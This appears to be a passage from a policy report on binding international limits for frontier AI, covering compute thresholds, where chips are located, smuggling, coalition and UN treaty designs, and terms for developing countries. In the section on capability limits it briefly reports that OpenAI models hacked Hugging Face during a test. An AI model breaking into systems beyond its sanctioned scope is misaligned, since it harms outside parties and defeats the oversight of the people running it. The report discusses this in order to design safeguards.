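Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants a single set of global principles and standards for AI. The group includes both the United States and China, which gives it an advantage over the coalitions that met in September and November. But Barbados, Pakistan and Bangladesh are not members, and Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo are represented only through the African Union. Principles that the G20 described as global could therefore meet the same objection as the Copenhagen Accord did.

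The second Global Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May, and Switzerland will host an AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June. If Britain published its draft principles before May, governments outside the G20 could comment on them at the Dialogue before the text is final.

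## Binding limits on frontier AI: whose acceptance is needed and what would win it

None of the forums now discussing frontier AI has a draft limit that governments could accept or refuse, so this section uses a hypothetical one. Suppose a treaty requires any developer planning a training run (the process that turns data into a model) of more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to report it to an international inspectorate and let outside testers examine the model. If the testers find that the model can break into a well-defended computer network without human help, the developer must stop training it. The developer also may not use or release the model until the treaty's members agree that its safeguards are good enough.

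The first number determines who has to comply. Researchers often measure computing power in units of Nvidia's H100 chip, which can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second. If the chips average half that speed, about 26,000 of them would take three months to perform 10^26 operations. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so one such run would use about 0.15% of it. The rule would cover large AI companies but almost no universities or ordinary businesses.

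Limiting what models can do would be simpler, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would prefer it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. The amount of compute is known in advance, while abilities can be tested only once a model exists and may already be dangerous. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July did so during a test, and the incident suggests that some existing models might cross the treaty's danger threshold. Members would have to decide whether the halt applied to models already in use.

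Testing is a sensible subject for a common rule. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* finds strong benefits from international cooperation on model evaluations and on oversight of companies that provide compute. But *The Governance Misspecification Problem* warns that rules fail when they rely on a stand-in for the real danger. A 1967 treaty banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing an orbit, which the treaty allowed. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on better wording only in 1979. AI developers could similarly stay below a limit on training compute by splitting one large run into several smaller ones or finding a more efficient method, so an AI treaty would need a much faster way to change its limit.

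### Where the computing power is

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

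Forecasts show little change in the American lead. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) puts the American share of AI data centre power capacity in 2030 at 73%, and the combined share of the ten largest national markets at 93%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that by 2031 China will have about 15% of the world's compute, Europe 5% and everyone else outside the United States 11%, which would leave the United States with 69%.

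A government does not necessarily control the data centres on its territory. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish activities on a country's territory from those of companies based there. Vietnam hosts four kinds of activity in the AI supply chain, but its own companies account for only one. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) compared American and Chinese operators across 775 data centres outside the United States. It found American but not Chinese operators in 26 countries, Chinese but not American operators in eight, and both in five. A host government can send inspectors into a building or cut its power, but the operator's home government may decide who can use the chips.

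The rule would therefore ask different things of four groups of states.

| Group | Examples | What the rule asks of them | What would probably sway them more |
|---|---|---|---|
| States whose firms build frontier models | United States, China | Report large runs, admit testers and stop dangerous models | Proof that the rival complies |
| Chip suppliers and data centre hosts | Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands; Britain, Malaysia | Track chips and inspect data centres | Proof for suppliers, a voice for hosts |
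| States that could catch up | Sweden and other mid-sized economies, if they pool resources | Accept the limit before they have such models | A voice in when the limit changes |
| The rest | Most UN members | Report large chip purchases and keep out unmonitored data centres | A voice, with money and expertise to use it |

The groups overlap, since the United States also designs chips and Britain might catch up. Nobody has asked these governments to choose between a say in the rules and proof of compliance, so the last column is an inference from how states behaved in earlier negotiations and what each would give up.

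### What each group would want

The United States and China already have a say, because the limit would achieve little without them, but neither can be sure the other would comply. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Inspections could reduce the fear of being overtaken, but they would not persuade a government that doubts the danger or objects to global rules in principle.

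Some American companies may now object less. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing frontier development until safety work and independent oversight catch up. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the idea but did not help work out the details. But Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that winning American support for a larger UN role would be "an extremely uphill task".

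Suppliers would want to know that nobody else will fill the orders they refuse. That is easier to promise for AI chips than for most goods. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need.

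Taiwan, the main chip supplier, also complicates the choice of forum because it is not a UN member, so a convention open only to UN members would leave it out. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear facilities, through an agreement with the agency and the United States. A coalition could adopt this more easily than the UN could, though China would have to tolerate it in either case.

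Countries that host data centres would have foreign inspectors entering buildings on their territory to check foreign companies. They would probably want a say in who inspects, what the inspectors may see and who pays if a halt leaves a data centre idle.

States that could catch up with the frontier would give up that chance by accepting a limit. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey propose in *Access is Not Safety* that mid-sized economies pool their chips, energy, researchers and data to build frontier models together. Europe has about a tenth as much compute in operation as the United States. Distributed training, in which data centres in different countries work on one model, could make pooling practical, but nobody has yet demonstrated the newest methods at the largest scale. These states would want a vote on when the limit changes, because a limit that never rises would leave them permanently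 behind.

Most other governments would have no large training runs to stop, but their cooperation would still be useful because a company could move chips to a country that doesn't check for such runs. These governments also have the most reason to doubt that a rule written by and for the leading powers would serve them. Developing countries joined the ozone treaty in large numbers after it offered them money and equal voting power, and these governments would probably want both.

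### Three ways to make the rule

States could start with a coalition that admits others later, negotiate a framework convention at the UN, or write a small binding agreement and connect it to a body that every state can join.

| | Open coalition | UN convention with protocols | Small agreement linked to a universal body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | About 82% of compute acquired since 2022 if the United States and China join, at most 18% without them | Possibly every UN member, but the limit binds only those that join its protocol | As for the coalition at first, with all states in the linked body |
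| Speed | Perhaps a year or two if the members agree on the danger | At least five years, if it takes as long as the cybercrime treaty | Slower than a coalition if both parts are new |
| Enforcement | Mutual inspection, with chips withheld from outsiders | Depends on the protocol and on majorities for later decisions | Inspectors from the universal body, penalties from the smaller group |
| Objection it meets | That the UN is too slow | That outsiders had no part in the rule | Part of each |

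Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States have published the most detailed proposal for a coalition. The United States and China would lead it, and it would admit as many other states as possible. Their draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the invented rule, and requires approval for those above 10^22. A technical body could pause any approved run that showed worrying abilities. The United States and China would form the initial executive council, and each could veto the technical body's decisions.

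Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines a wider starting group, the members of NATO plus China. Finke recommends that the limit last for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for raising it. A member could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so members would have time to respond if an outsider bought enough chips to match them. The clause makes joining less risky for the leading powers, but it would also give other members little time to react if one of those powers left to resume training.

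Drafts for the UN route are less detailed. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which French and international civil society groups launched in September 2025, asked for an agreement by the end of 2026 to ban certain AI uses and behaviours everywhere. It suggested that either the General Assembly pass a resolution inviting negotiations or willing states launch them through a ministerial statement. Neither had happened by early December. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a separate draft, the Munich Convention on AI, Data and Human Rights, whose supporters want to combine European and African traditions and link AI rules to development.

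The Council of Europe's AI treaty, opened for signature in 2024, shows that a framework can omit duties directed at general-purpose models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the eight jurisdictions in its sample that negotiated or signed the treaty took on no such duty. Helping to draft the treaty was evidently not enough to make some countries sign it. Five Latin American countries took part in the drafting, but no developing country had signed by July 2025, according to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026).

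Belfield's proposal comes closest to the third design. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes it, an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA would work alongside national rules and a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Belfield also wants the United States and its allies to develop frontier AI through a public-private partnership, which outsiders might see as a club.

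The nuclear precedent suggests that an inspecting body could be set up before the treaty it serves. Governments agreed on the IAEA's statute in 1956, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which relies on the agency's inspectors, entered into force in 1970. For AI, a universal body could start by training testers and publishing their methods, then inspect for a smaller treaty once one existed. This would meet the objection about participation only if the body's members could influence the thresholds, which the smaller treaty's parties would otherwise set on their own.

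The Mine Ban Treaty is a weak precedent for a limit on frontier AI, although the red-lines campaign cites it as proof that middle powers can make binding rules even when the largest military powers refuse. A country that gives up landmines makes its own fields safer whatever other countries do, but a country without frontier developers gains little by promising not to train frontier models.

### What the proposals offer developing countries

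Scher and colleagues would offer new members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Executive council members would fund the regular budget, so a poor country could join without contributing to that budget, but the country would have no right to a council seat. The council could invite other countries to its debates. Any member planning a training run above 10^22 operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors.

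That would affect modest projects. A university in Kenya could train a medical model with 10^23 operations on 100 H100s in a little over three weeks. It would need permission from Washington and Beijing, although the technical body could create an exception for medical technology. The university would also have to keep its chips in a monitored facility, since the draft allows at most 16 H100-equivalents outside one. Under the invented rule, the university would not have to report anything.

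*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) starts from the needs of developing countries and recommends training, controlled transfers of compute and algorithms, and AI development funds at the UN, the World Bank and regional banks. These measures would give developing countries more reason to join, but transfers of compute could also help a recipient train a dangerous model. Finke's scenario gives developing countries much less attention. In it, the signatories would press other states to sign, which might work but would give those states no say in the terms.

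### Which duties can differ

The ozone treaty gave developing countries higher limits for years. Doing the same in an AI treaty could defeat its purpose. If the limit on training runs were ten times higher in poorer countries until 2035, an American company could rent a data centre in one of them and train a model there that it could not legally train at home. Extra CFC use added to the damage gradually, but in a weakest-link problem, one exempt model could cause the harm the treaty was meant to prevent.

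A treaty that bound companies wherever they operate would close only part of this gap, because it would cover the American company but not a local one that bought the same chips. The limit therefore has to be the same everywhere.

Other duties can vary between countries with little risk. A country without a large data centre could send the inspectorate a short statement once a year, while the United States and China would report every training run above the threshold. A government without trained inspectors could have five years to pass detailed laws if it banned covered training in the meantime or borrowed inspectors from the international body. The temporary ban would barely affect most countries, but it would hurt a country such as Malaysia that wants to attract data centres, so such countries would need help with inspections before the treaty took effect.

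The treaty could also require the countries that create most of the risk to pay for inspections and fund testers in other countries. This would follow the climate principle that the countries most responsible should do more, without giving any country a weaker limit.

### Chips as leverage

A coalition could put pressure on outsiders by refusing to sell them chips. Scher and colleagues' draft would do this, and the small number of suppliers makes it feasible. Like the ozone treaty's trade restrictions, the refusal would end for any country that joined.

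Export controls have reduced China's access to chips but have not ended it. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. The true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Even 290,000 would be enough for 11 simultaneous training runs at the invented threshold. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites another estimate, of more than 450,000 chips in 2024 and 2025.

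Some of these chips apparently pass through third countries. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The mismatch does not prove smuggling, but it shows why a coalition would need the help of customs officers in countries that have no frontier developers.

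China cannot easily replace foreign chips yet. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Chip controls therefore give the United States and its allies some leverage over China, and much more over small countries with no suppliers of their own. They give others little leverage over the United States, which has most of the chips. A coalition that relied mainly on chip controls would put the least pressure on the United States, the country with the most frontier developers. FATF's lists have put similarly uneven pressure on countries in banking.

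### Testing and access in exchange for a limit

Countries without frontier models could reasonably ask for something in return for accepting the limit. A possible starting point is the Global Fund for AI and the network for building AI skills that the UN Secretary-General announced in July (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026). Both could be useful before there is a treaty.

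Part of the money could pay for regional testing centres whose staff examine the same models as the international inspectorate. If American testers declared a model too dangerous to share, experts in Nairobi or São Paulo could repeat the tests and challenge the result. This would partly answer the gatekeeping charge, because outsiders could check whether a restriction was based on risk, but others would still make the decision if the centres could only advise.

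Access to AI services is also valuable, but even close allies cannot rely on promised access that one government can withdraw. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey recount that Anthropic gave European organisations access to its Claude Mythos 5 model on 2 June so they could find flaws in critical software. Ten days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals. It lifted the order on 1 July.

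A treaty could make access to models a right and require a joint decision to suspend it. Members could use them through monitored data centres without receiving the models themselves, which would reduce the risk of leaks. Hospitals and schools would benefit substantially, but their countries would remain customers.

Access and testing centres are therefore probably not enough to answer the gatekeeping charge. Pakistan or India would also have reason to ask for a vote on the danger threshold, proof that the leaders had stopped their own covered runs, and a fixed date for reviewing the limit, which Finke's proposal includes. Countries that could catch up would care most about who controlled the organisation that decided what happened next.

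### The case for starting with a few states

The best argument for starting with a small group of countries is that the limit gets harder to enforce every year. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds a year as methods improve. At that rate, a model that needs 26,000 H100s for three months today would need about 8,700 next year, and about 107 after five years if a UN treaty took that long to negotiate. The estimate comes from past trends and may not hold that long, but even much slower progress would greatly increase the number of possible developers.

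Those developers would also be harder for inspectors to detect. Satellites can reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, according to research that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. They expect inspectors to be able to keep monitoring known facilities and tracking new chips as the threshold falls, but they do not expect finding hidden chips to remain workable. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI could trace about 15.7 million to their owners. An early agreement could register many of the rest while most were still in large facilities.

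Two governments could now cover most of the world's compute. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if they imposed penalties larger than the cost of compliance, careful developers would no longer lose business to reckless ones. The two governments might also find it easier to promise to share the benefits before either knows who will win. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a state with a 20% chance of gaining all the power from superintelligence might prefer a guaranteed 20% share, but a state that has already won has no such reason to share.

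Countries outside the initial group would benefit from this protection too. A government that has no influence over American or Chinese developers today might rather accept a limit it did not help write than go five more years without one.

### The case against

A limit adopted only by the states that could agree quickly would not work, because the most important training runs would continue in the United States and China. The states that adopted it might even lose influence if their developers moved abroad.

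If the United States and China did agree, however, the fall in the compute needed would be a reason to include other countries early. At 26,000 chips, the two governments could cover most of the relevant facilities themselves, but at 107 they would need honest customs officers, inspectors and prosecutors in nearly every country. The coalition could probably pressure governments into passing the necessary laws, as FATF has done, but officials who saw the limit as a way to protect American and Chinese companies would have little reason to look hard for hidden chips. Some governments might even support secret projects.

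An early agreement could also fix the wrong rule in place. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that many proposals depend on tools that are not ready, such as chips that measure their own use reliably. This objection is weaker in a treaty's first years, because inspectors could work on site without those tools. It becomes stronger as the threshold falls and inspectors have far more sites to visit. A council of two members, each with a veto, might then be unable to agree on a necessary change.

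The two leading powers could answer part of this objection by giving each new member a vote on later thresholds when it joins, before they need its help to find small clusters of chips. This would leave them with less control than Scher and colleagues' draft gives them. But a limit that will eventually depend on inspectors in Malaysia or Kenya is more likely to last if those governments have had a chance to change it.
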